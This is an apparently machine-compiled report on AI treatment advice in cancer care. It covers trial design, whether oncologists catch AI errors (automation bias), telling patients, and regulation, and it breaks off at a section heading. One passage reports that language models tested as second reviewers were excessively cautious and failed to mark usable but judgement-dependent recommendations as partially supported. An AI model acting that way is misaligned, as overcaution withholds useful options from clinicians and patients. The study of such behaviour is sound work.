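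Trial NCT07504367, at Sun Yat-sen University in China, tests language models more directly, but it randomises doctors rather than patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Large Language Models Assist in Tumor MDT* describes 40 junior doctors who will write tumour board reports on 20 patients, although it also gives an enrolment of 60. Half the doctors will have a language model, and half will use Google, papers and textbooks. Three experts will score the reports. *AI language tools to help tumor care teams write MDT reports* lists the main measures as the accuracy of the recommendations and the time taken. The trial could show that junior doctors write better plans with AI, but it can't show whether patients do better.

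Another Chinese trial, NCT06824792, plans to treat 3,000 patients with advanced cancer. Each patient and their doctor will choose from a list of standard treatments ranked by an AI system. The trial will measure how long patients live without their cancer growing, but it has no control group. It had not begun recruiting when its registry entry was last updated, in February 2025.

HemaGuide's developers have not said whether their planned trial of care quality and long-term outcomes will be randomised. Zoller and colleagues recommend that future evaluations use measures closer to patient outcomes and have independent outside experts judge the results.

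The evidence comes closer to showing a benefit when AI advises on something other than the choice of cancer treatment. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, a review, describes a Danish model that predicts the risk of dying within a year of bowel cancer surgery. Hospital staff gave higher-risk patients more intensive care around the operation. Severe complications affected 19.1% of the 194 patients treated this way and 28.0% of those who had standard care. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements at the hospital may account for some of the gap.

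### A trial that could show a benefit

A trial could randomly assign whether a board sees the AI's advice for each patient, then compare survival. A difference would be hard to detect, though, because the advice usually doesn't change the board's recommendation. In one study that the same review cites, AI input during live board meetings refined 10.3% of final recommendations and replaced 3.4%.

Suppose that the AI's plan differs from the board's in 20% of cases, and that the board adopts the AI's plan in half of those. Suppose also that the AI's plan is much better, raising two-year survival from 50% to 60% among the patients who receive it instead of the board's. Only one patient in ten gets a different plan, so survival across the whole group rises by one percentage point. A trial would need about 78,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

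If the trial randomised only the patients about whom the board and the AI disagree, the expected difference would be five points and about 3,100 patients would be enough. I think this is the more practical design. It could work as follows:

1. The board records its plan before anyone sees the AI's, and the software works from the same records.
2. Where the plans differ, specialists from outside the hospital remove any case in which either plan is unsafe.
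3. Chance decides whether the board sees the AI's plan and reconsiders, or simply reconsiders for the same length of time. This separates the effect of the AI from that of a second discussion.
4. Researchers follow every patient, including those who never receive the recommended treatment, and compare survival, serious side effects and quality of life.

Finding 3,100 disagreements would take about 16,000 board cases, so many hospitals would have to take part. The cases should include older patients and those with relapses or other illnesses. The software would also have to stay fixed or change only at planned points, because otherwise nobody would know which version the result applied to.

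A trial that randomises individual patients may underestimate how useful the AI is, because a board that has seen it suggest a drug for one patient may think of that drug for the next, even if the next patient is in the control group. Randomising whole hospitals or clinics avoids this problem but takes more patients. This design is feasible in cancer care. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* reports a trial of this kind in a network of Tennessee clinics, in which an algorithm prompted palliative care by default.

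For molecular recommendations, a trial also has to separate the benefit of the software from that of the drugs. The ROME trial, reported in *Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors*, tested whether matching helps by randomising patients between treatment matched to their tumour's genes and standard care. To test the software, both groups would need genomic profiling and a molecular tumour board, with only one board using AI.

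## Does the oncologist's review catch the AI's errors?

No trial has yet shown that AI treatment advice helps patients, so the oncologist's review is the main protection against bad advice. Oncologists catch some of the AI's errors but not all, and nobody seems to have measured what share of wrong treatment plans they catch in routine care. The closest evidence comes from a small study at a German tumour board, a study of radiation doses, and experiments in which doctors received wrong advice, mostly about diagnosis. In several of these experiments, doctors gave up correct answers after seeing the wrong advice.

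### What a proper check involves

A reviewer has to compare the AI's plan with the patient's record, current evidence and what the patient wants. Two of the examples below come from *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026), which tested two language models at a tumour board in Mainz, Germany.

| Check | What the reviewer does | Example of an error |
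|---|---|---|
| Facts | Compares the diagnosis, stage and past treatments with the original reports | In Mainz, a model mistook the taking of a tissue sample for an operation that had left tumour behind |
| Sources | Opens the source behind each important claim and asks whether it fits this patient | HemaGuide relied on a trial that required a different BRAF mutation |
| Approval | Looks up the drug's current approval for this type and stage of cancer | A database from 2025 would omit a chemotherapy option approved in 2026 |
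| Contraindications | Checks organ function, other illnesses, other drugs and earlier radiation | In Mainz, models overlooked earlier radiotherapy that was in the documents |
| Omitted options | Lists the reasonable treatments independently and looks for any that are missing | Gemini proposed palliative chemotherapy for patients whose board had chosen surgery |
| Patient's aims | Asks what the patient hopes for and would refuse | A plan might send a mother to a distant hospital that she has already turned down |

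Omitted treatment options are the hardest errors to check for. To notice that the AI left out surgery, an oncologist has to think the case through from the start, which is much of the work the software was supposed to save.

I have found no study that timed all six checks in an ordinary clinic. The oncologist who checked every claim in the Brazilian breast cancer plans needed 95 minutes per case, so ten cases for a weekly board would take nearly 16 hours. In the Ukrainian study, boards with AI advice took 4.9 minutes to decide on each case. Checking the AI's output could therefore take up much of the time it saves. *Putting the I in AML*, a review of AI in leukaemia, reports that preparing a case in the Augsburg study took a median of 15.2 minutes with ChatGPT, compared with 34.7 minutes for the experts, so a 20-minute check would use up the saving.

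Clinicians seem confident that they can review the AI's plans. Spiess and colleagues asked them whether OncoBrain's output was easy to review, correct or override. The specialists all gave it 5 out of 5, and the other two groups averaged 4.2. These scores record opinions and do not show whether the clinicians found the AI's errors.

### The tumour board in Mainz

Buhr and colleagues ran two small models, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary laptop. They prompted the models to follow German guidelines but did not include the guidelines' text. The board discussed 17 patients as usual and agreed on a plan for each before seeing the models' advice. An ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change a plan only if a model's advice revealed something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

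In one of 17 cases (6%), Gemma flagged an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added a follow-up examination to its recommendation. With so few patients, the true rate of such changes could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%.

Board members also recognised a good deal of bad advice. They judged Gemma's advice potentially hazardous in 25 of 93 ratings (27%) and gpt-oss-20b's in 14 of 83 (17%). Several members rated each case, so these are shares of ratings, not of patients. Some of the advice left out treatment after surgery for patients with risk factors, and some added it for patients without them.

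Conditions in Mainz made errors easier to catch. The specialists had already committed to a plan, and the questionnaire asked them directly about hazards. They also had little reason to trust the models, because Gemma's first choice of treatment matched the board's in only six of the 17 cases and gpt-oss-20b's in seven. The study had no independent list of errors, so it cannot show how many the board missed.

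### Changing a radiation dose

Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, studied how doctors respond to AI advice about radiotherapy. Nine evaluators considered eight past patients with lung cancer, and eight evaluators considered nine with liver cancer. For each patient, they chose a dose for the rest of the treatment. They then saw the dose that a program called ARCliDS recommended, with its estimates of tumour control and side effects, and could revise their choice.

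The evaluators changed 41 of 72 lung decisions (57%) and 34 of 72 liver decisions (47%), mostly towards the recommended dose. Two evaluators changed none of their lung decisions. One explained that several trials had found no benefit from higher doses in lung cancer, so it was "hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". In liver cancer, the same doctor cut one patient's dose from 7 to 4 gray per session after ARCliDS recommended 4.2. The other evaluator who changed no lung decisions had given every lung recommendation the highest possible trust score, so doctors' stated trust in an AI may be a poor predictor of how they use its advice.

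With ARCliDS, the evaluators' doses also became more alike. This helps if the recommendation is good, but a bad one could move several doctors towards the same wrong dose. Nobody knew the best dose for these patients, so the study cannot show whether a change corrected a mistake or introduced one. Niraula and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance, but for the same reason it would have been hard to detect.

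### What doctors do with wrong advice

To find out whether reviewers catch errors, researchers need cases with known answers and some incorrect advice. They can then test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

In an often-cited experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The drop may be smaller in practice, because AI products in clinical use are wrong far less often than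 this and no patient depended on the readings in the experiment.

An AI can also mislead doctors by not flagging a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined cancers that an AI had missed. They found a median of 71% of them without the AI, but only 39% when they used it. An oncologist may similarly overlook a good option that an AI's plan leaves out.

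Language models can have the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in three of GPT-4o's six answers. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the group with the planted errors scored significantly lower than the other group.

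Two other studies come closer to treatment decisions. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when software wrongly warned that a drug was unsuitable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians decided whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. They could see the patients' outcomes, but DHInsights reports that they still tended to trust the AI when those outcomes contradicted it. Unlike an oncologist, however, they had no medical history to consult.

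Oncologists may be especially likely to defer to an AI on treatment plans because the plans take so long to check, whereas a radiologist can look at a mammogram again in seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that people defer to an AI more often when its answer is harder to verify.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence that doctors don't copy a model's output wholesale, but the comparison would probably miss a few errors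 carried over from the chatbot.

### Rejecting correct advice

A doctor who distrusts everything the AI produces will also make avoidable mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) asked 22 endoscopists to look for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that raises the risk of cancer. When the endoscopists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 86 of 240 decisions. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the correct answer in 20 of 70. Ignoring good advice was the more common mistake, and endoscopists often could explain it only by saying that the advice "did not feel right".

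Something similar may have happened in Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but the trial did not test either explanation.

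A later trial, which tested decisions about treatment and further tests, had better results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians worked through up to five cases each, and half of the physicians used GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it, and took about two minutes longer per case.

GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so there is no sign that the physicians improved on its answers. The trial was also a poor test of whether they caught errors, because the main score gave credit for good answers but did not penalise wrong ones. In a separate rating, the likelihood of harm was high for 4.2% of answers with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it, and medium for 8.5% and 11.4% respectively.

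### How many errors get through

An overall improvement can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw a sourced answer from CORA, a language model with retrieval, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table uses counts from this study and the endoscopy study to separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

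| Study | AI's answer | Decisions | Doctors right without AI | Doctors right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Chanda and colleagues | Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| Roser and colleagues | Right | 880 | 640 (73%) | 715 (81%) |
| Roser and colleagues | Wrong | 154 | 70 (45%) | 55 (36%) |

When the AI was wrong, doctors using it reached the right answer only about a third of the time, less often than they did without it. They still did better overall with the AI because it was right in more than 85% of cases. The cases were diagnostic videos and exam-style questions, so the rate at which oncologists catch errors in treatment plans could be quite different.

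Suppose an AI makes serious errors in 70 of 1,000 recommendations, about the rate of significant errors in the myeloma records study. If reviewers catch 80% of them, 14 get through. If they catch half, 35 do, and if they catch a third, about 47 do.

Reviewers can also replace good advice with something worse. If they did this with 2% of the 930 sound recommendations, they would add about 19 bad decisions, more than the 14 errors a careful reviewer would miss. A high override rate is therefore not evidence of good review unless someone checks whether the overrides were right.

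A more accurate AI may also make reviewers less careful. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of the safety of AI medical advice, warns that high accuracy can make doctors more likely to miss the AI's errors. Suppose a better AI makes only 20 serious errors per 1,000 recommendations, but its less careful reviewers catch only a quarter of them. Fifteen errors would get through, one more than with the worse AI and the careful reviewers.

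Reviewers may also lose skill. Sánchez describes a Polish study of colonoscopies performed without AI, before and after four centres began using AI routinely. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after. Differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop, but an oncologist who rarely plans a treatment unaided might similarly become worse at judging the AI's plans.

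### Deciding before seeing the AI's plan

One remedy is for the oncologist to write down a plan before opening the AI's. Any option the AI has left out then shows up as a difference between the two. Agudo and colleagues tested this order with members of the public, who used advice from a supposed AI to judge whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement.

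Deciding first doesn't solve the problem, though. The physicians in the dermatology study always answered first, and they still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. It also isn't clear that the order matters much for doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. Deciding first takes longer, too, because the doctor has to plan the treatment and then review the AI's plan.

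Alternatively, the AI could check the doctor's plan. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a tool called AI Consult reviewed clinicians' decisions during real visits and marked possible errors in red. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits with a red mark at the first check fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed at 45–50% among those who did not see them. Those who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes, or at least what AI Consult marked as mistakes. Human raters in the study often disagreed about what was an error.

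### Showing sources and uncertainty

Sources help doctors accept good advice. When the doctors in the dermatology study were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to CORA's answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a source supported it, but in only 34.0% if they did not.

Sources can also make bad advice more convincing. When the physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged which sources supported CORA, so the sources may not explain the whole gap. Still, this is another reason not to accept advice just because its citations seem to support it.

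The evidence is mixed on whether explanations of the AI's advice help clinicians catch its errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when they saw a visual explanation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which researchers secretly altered 30% of an AI's breast cancer ratings. Explanations made radiologists less likely to follow the wrong ratings, whether they saw the AI's rating before or after their own reading.

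Showing doctors how certain the AI is seems promising. In the endoscopy study, the AI marked suspicious areas on the video, and the marking sometimes flickered. The marking was stable in 82.2% of the cases where endoscopists corrected a mistake, but in only 37.5% of the cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. An unstable marking was therefore a useful warning sign, but Roser and colleagues did not test whether showing doctors a confidence score would help.

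### Warnings and training

A warning about a particular answer can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. They worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each answer, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

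The trial cannot show which part of the warning helped, because the group saw both parts. The effect may also be smaller in practice, because half of the trial's cases contained errors and doctors might stop looking at a traffic light that is nearly always green. The light will also be wrongly green if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

General warnings have a weaker effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify images of fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made them less likely to follow its errors than telling them it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements mean the same thing. But in another of their experiments, people who were warned still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

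Training alone is not enough either, since wrong advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even after their 20-hour course. The study had no untrained comparison group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the wrong advice.

### Adding a second reader

The second reader could be another language model, but current models may be too cautious for the job. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model set-ups on molecular tumour board recommendations. Some recommendations had evidence behind them but still needed an oncologist's judgement, for example because the patient was frail or information was missing. The models failed to label 83.3% to 100% of these as "partially supported". Their overall safety scores were still high because the scores did not penalise excessive caution enough. A second reader like this could lead oncologists to reject useful options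 or ignore its warnings.

A second oncologist could catch more errors, but only if the two reviews are reasonably independent. In the example with 70 serious errors, one reviewer who catches half misses 35. If a second reviewer independently catches half as well, about 18 remain. But if the same persuasive explanation misleads both, nearly all 35 could still get through. The same risk applies to a tumour board whose members have all read the same AI summary, so at least one of them should work from the original records.

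## What should patients be told, and what is their part in the decision?

Two oncologists can check every fact in an AI's plan and still recommend a treatment the patient does not want. Reviewing the plan therefore cannot replace a conversation with the patient, whose wishes tumour boards seldom discuss. Doctors, patients and lawmakers disagree about whether the oncologist must mention the AI in that conversation.

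### What the conversation adds

A case summary may record mild numbness in the fingers after chemotherapy, but not that the patient repairs watches and would accept a shorter life to keep working. It also leaves out who will drive the patient to hospital and how much unpaid leave the treatment will require. One patient may want to delay the next cycle until after a daughter's wedding, and another may want to stop treatment altogether. Software asked for the next drug will probably name one, so the oncologist has to raise the possibility of stopping.

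Trials and guidelines do not always reflect what patients want from treatment. Chen and Gale, in *Physician-Complementing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, point out that cancer trials usually measure how long patients live, or how long they live without their cancer growing. Guidelines then assume that patients value these outcomes most, but some would rather avoid pain or spend less time in hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Tumor Evolution*, a review, makes a similar criticism of AI models that aim for the longest survival. It adds that some disagreements between AI and oncologists arise because the oncologist has taken the patient's values into account.

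Chen and Gale suggest using one AI agent to work out how much a patient values each outcome, partly from medical records, and another to rank the treatments accordingly. This might help the patient prepare for the appointment. But the records show what the patient accepted earlier, perhaps when healthier, so the patient would still have to confirm the ranking.

### One prostate cancer, two reasonable choices

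Suppose a 66-year-old man has a small, slow-growing prostate cancer. His urologist confirms that guidelines allow either radiotherapy now or active surveillance, which means regular tests and treatment only if the cancer grows. An AI system recommends radiotherapy because it lowers the risk of metastasis. The table gives invented figures for 100 men like him.

| Outcome within 15 years | Surveillance | Radiotherapy now |
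|---|---|---|
| Metastasis | 8 | 4 |
| Death from prostate cancer | 3 | 3 |
| Lasting bowel, urinary or sexual problems from treatment | 15 | 40 |

Radiotherapy prevents four metastases and causes lasting problems in 25 more men, or about six for each metastasis prevented. Whether that is worth it depends on the man. One whose brother died of prostate cancer and who lies awake before every blood test may choose radiotherapy, while one who cares for a disabled wife and lives two hours from the clinic may prefer surveillance to 20 trips for treatment.

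The AI got the facts right. It ranked the options by metastasis, but it would have recommended surveillance from the same figures if it had ranked them by lasting problems. The urologist should therefore show the man both columns instead of presenting the AI's choice as the default.

In *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, Hantel, Walsh and colleagues (2024) asked 204 US oncologists what they would do if an FDA-approved AI recommended a different regimen from theirs. The most common answer, given by 75 of them (36.8%), was to present both regimens and let the patient decide.

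Offering the patient both the AI's plan and the oncologist's works when the two plans serve different aims. It is a bad idea if the AI has overlooked kidney failure, because the patient would then be choosing between a sound plan and a mistake. The oncologist has to find out why the plans differ before offering both.

### How far patients trust AI advice

In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026) put a similar choice to 110 men on active surveillance. None would have accepted an AI's recommendation for treatment without further checks, and only five would have dismissed it. Most would have considered it and then asked their doctor or done their own research.

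Radiotherapy patients in Munich had much less experience of AI than professionals who treat such patients. Moser, Buchecker and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes toward large language model-based Artificial Intelligence systems as an information source*, surveyed 400 patients and 200 professionals, about half of whom were physicians. They report that 18.2% of the patients and 69.5% of the professionals used language models. However, they asked whether people had ever interacted with an AI such as ChatGPT, so these figures include anyone who had tried one for any purpose.

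The patients' median age was 64 and the professionals' was 40.5. The professionals also answered an online invitation, which probably attracted people who like technology. The survey ended in February 2025, and more patients have probably tried a chatbot since then. In the survey, 77% of professionals expected patients to rely on language models in future, compared with 29.1% of patients.

Two other surveys asked directly about AI in treatment. *Patients' Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care* (Santos Teles, Bryl and colleagues, 2026) surveyed patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering clinics. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* (Colliver, Parisini and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in the UK, 85% of whom were current or former cancer patients.

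| Survey | People | Trust or acceptance | Concerns and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moser and colleagues | 400 patients | 65.8% would keep trusting doctors more than AI | 71.5% said AI could not fully replace talking with a doctor |
| Santos Teles and colleagues | 330 patients | 64.8% were comfortable with AI in treatment planning | 49.1% worried about losing human contact, 47.9% about errors |
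| Colliver and colleagues | 475 people | 36% were unsure about AI in their treatment or unwilling to accept it | 84% wanted assurance that professionals would stay involved |
| Chai and colleagues | 110 men | Median trust was 6 out of 10 for AI and 8 for urologists | 57.3% worried about errors, 48.2% about a lack of human oversight |

About two thirds of people in both the New York and UK surveys accepted AI in treatment, but only 3% of the UK group completely trusted AI to make accurate and unbiased healthcare decisions. The samples may be unusually favourable to AI, since more than three quarters of the New York patients had a college degree, and Chai and colleagues recruited mainly through a newsletter, with an estimated response rate of 5.5%. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, only 41.8% of 13,480 patients with all kinds of illness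 trusted AI to give accurate information about their response to therapy.

Patients seem to accept AI largely because they expect a doctor to check it. Since doctors miss some of its errors, telling patients "your doctor has reviewed this" may reassure them more than it should. Telling them what the doctor checked would be more honest.

### For and against telling patients

Telling patients about the use of AI can help them catch some errors. A patient who knows that software summarised the record can ask to see the summary, and may notice that it leaves out an earlier treatment. Openness could also build trust. In the survey by Chai and colleagues, 39.1% of the men said that transparency about the use of AI would make them trust it more. In the focus groups described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists often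 agreed that patients should know, especially when AI contributes to a diagnosis or treatment plan.

Physicians in those groups worried that notices would overwhelm patients and add paperwork. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture, and whether a doctor on call should have to disclose looking something up at night. Of the 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, five saw no need to mention AI if a radiologist reviews the result, while ten wanted patients to be informed and able to consent.

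The suture comparison is weak for treatment advice, because a different suture rarely changes which treatment a patient gets. The worry about overwhelming patients is more serious, but a notice can be short. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found that disclosing AI's role did not greatly reduce patients' satisfaction, and that patients preferred the briefest wording. That study looked at replies to patients' messages, and people may react differently when AI has helped to choose their chemotherapy.

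Patients have good reason to know about software that affected the choice of treatment, though it makes little sense to mention every spelling checker or search engine. An oncologist could cover the main points briefly by saying that a program suggested the drug because of the patient's gene test, and that the oncologist checked the suggestion against the guideline and the patient's kidney test results.

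### Should consent be separate?

Consent goes further than disclosure, because a patient who is asked for consent can refuse. In a survey by Hantel and colleagues, 81.4% of oncologists thought patients should consent to the use of AI in treatment decisions, compared with 56.4% for diagnosis. Oncologists without AI training were more likely to want consent for treatment decisions. The survey ended in July 2023, before most current systems existed.

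Some patients also want a say in whether AI is used in their care. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 heart patients (66.7% of those surveyed) considered it important to be involved in this decision. Others were content to leave it to their care team but still wanted to know whether AI was used.

Refusing the use of AI is hard in practice because members of a tumour board cannot forget an AI summary they have already read. The hospital would have to ask the patient beforehand and offer a way to prepare the case without AI, which might take longer. The patient also consents to the treatment itself, after hearing its risks and alternatives, and a second consent form for AI could distract from that discussion.

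*Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, an interview study in Northern Ireland, includes a possible compromise from one member of the public, who thought that patients should have a choice while an AI tool is being tested, but not once it is proven. By that standard, patients should have a choice about treatment-planning software now, since no trial has shown that it improves outcomes. Separate consent also seems justified when a tool sends identifiable records outside the hospital for purposes other than the patient's care. For an established tool whose output a clinician checks, a brief explanation during the normal consent discussion is probably enough.

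### Disclosure laws in California and Texas

Knutsson (2026) reported in January that no single federal law in the United States requires broad disclosure of AI in healthcare. State laws differ, particularly on whether a clinician's review removes the duty to tell the patient.

When generative AI writes or speaks a message about a patient's clinical information, the California Legislature's *California AB 3030* (2024) requires the message to include a disclaimer and explain how to contact a person. Messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed are exempt. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024), the review must take place before the message is sent, and the law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

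AB 3030 covers AI communications to patients but not AI advice to doctors. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) notes that the state's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to disclose their use of AI to patients either.

Texas has no such exception for reviewed material. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment based on a patient's medical record to review the records the AI creates and tell patients that they use it. Penalties can reach $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one.

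A second Texas law, *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (Texas Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires providers who use AI in relation to a treatment to tell the patient about it by the day the treatment starts. In an emergency, they can tell the patient as soon as reasonably possible afterwards.

| Situation | California's AB 3030 | The two Texas laws |
|---|---|---|
| An oncologist checks an AI plan and explains it in person | No notice | Notice |
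| AI drafts a message about treatment and a doctor reads it before sending | No notice | Notice |
| AI sends such a message without a clinician's review | Disclaimer and contact instructions | Notice |

It is less clear what a Texas oncologist has to say. Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* points out that S.B. 1188 does not specify how to disclose. The second law requires a notice telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, which suits a chatbot better than software that only the tumour board sees. The notice can also be a link to a web page, so a hospital might comply without the patient learning what the AI did.

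California's exception depends on the review being effective. A commentary on LexBlog urges providers not to let review become a rubber stamp, and mentions concerns that the exception could give patients a false sense of security. The evidence on automation bias supports these concerns. Under AB 3030, providers might be able to omit the disclaimer after either a hurried glance or a careful check, and patients would have no way to tell which had taken place.

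Most other recent state laws on AI in clinical care are narrower. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) lists new consent rules for therapy sessions in Maine, Rhode Island and Colorado. Louisiana and Rhode Island require notice when AI records or documents a visit. Colorado's revised AI law largely exempts healthcare providers covered by federal privacy rules.

### When patients bring their own AI second opinion

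Patients also use AI without their doctors. *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* (Flinn, 2026) cites a March poll in which about one in three US adults had used AI for health information in the past year. About a fifth of these users said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider. A ChatGPT feature that lets US adults connect their medical records has been rolling out since July. Patients can also use free tools made for cancer, such as OpenOncology, which ranks drugs by a patient's genetic findings. The FDA has not cleared any of the free tools that Flinn describes.

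Advice from a chatbot can be useful. Joel Granoff, a healthcare consultant in Texas, had a suspicious area on an MRI scan, but his first biopsy did not confirm cancer and his doctor suggested waiting. Granoff gave ChatGPT his scan reports and a chart of where the needle had gone, and it replied that the biopsy had missed the suspicious area. Granoff does have prostate cancer, though one success does not show how often chatbots are right. In this case, a doctor could check the claim by comparing the chart with the scan.

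Doctors may have to ask patients about their conversations with AI. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey conducted through social media, 71.8% of respondents thought doctors should ask whether patients had used AI before a visit. Of the 519 people who had done so, 428 said they had not told a doctor. Some of them may never have gone to the appointment, so the survey does not show how many patients keep their AI use from their doctors.

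An oncologist reviewing a chatbot's second opinion needs to see what the patient typed and uploaded as well as the answer. Suppose a woman with colorectal cancer entered only "BRAF V600E", and the chatbot recommended the melanoma regimen. The oncologist can show her that she left out her cancer type and explain why it changes the treatment.

Checking a chatbot's long answer in full could take more than an hour, so the oncologist should start with any claim that would change the treatment and open its source. If the chatbot has found a suitable trial or a missed test result, the case should go back to the tumour board. If its advice is wrong, the patient deserves a specific reason, not just a warning about chatbots. Agreement between the patient's chatbot and the hospital's software is not strong confirmation, because both may have made the same mistake.

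The questions a patient asked a chatbot can be as informative as its answers. Someone who asked how long they could safely postpone chemotherapy may have a trip or a family event in mind, or may be thinking about stopping. The oncologist can ask why before discussing the next treatment.

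## Which rules apply to the software and to its review?

The oncologist's review has a different legal role in the United States, the European Union and Japan. In the US, software that lets clinicians check the basis for its recommendations can fall outside device regulation. The EU regulates the software whether or not clinicians can do this, and from August 2028 its AI Act will also require makers and hospitals to provide for human oversight. Japan's public insurance pays for genomic profiling only if a molecular tumour board reviews the result. None of the three jurisdictions requires evidence that reviewers catch the software's errors.

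### The four US criteria

Under US law, software that a company sells to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA can demand evidence that it is safe and effective. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains how the agency applies the exemption, lists four criteria. A program must meet all of them:

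1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from other measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
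4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The criteria concern what the developer intends the software to do, so an exempt program would probably stay exempt even if a tumour board accepted every recommendation without reading it. Software that advises patients directly fails the third criterion, so it is a device.

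Congress also excluded from the exemption any software that meets the legal test for the highest-risk class of device. After giving notice and inviting comments, the health secretary can also withdraw the exemption from a program that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What changed in January 2026

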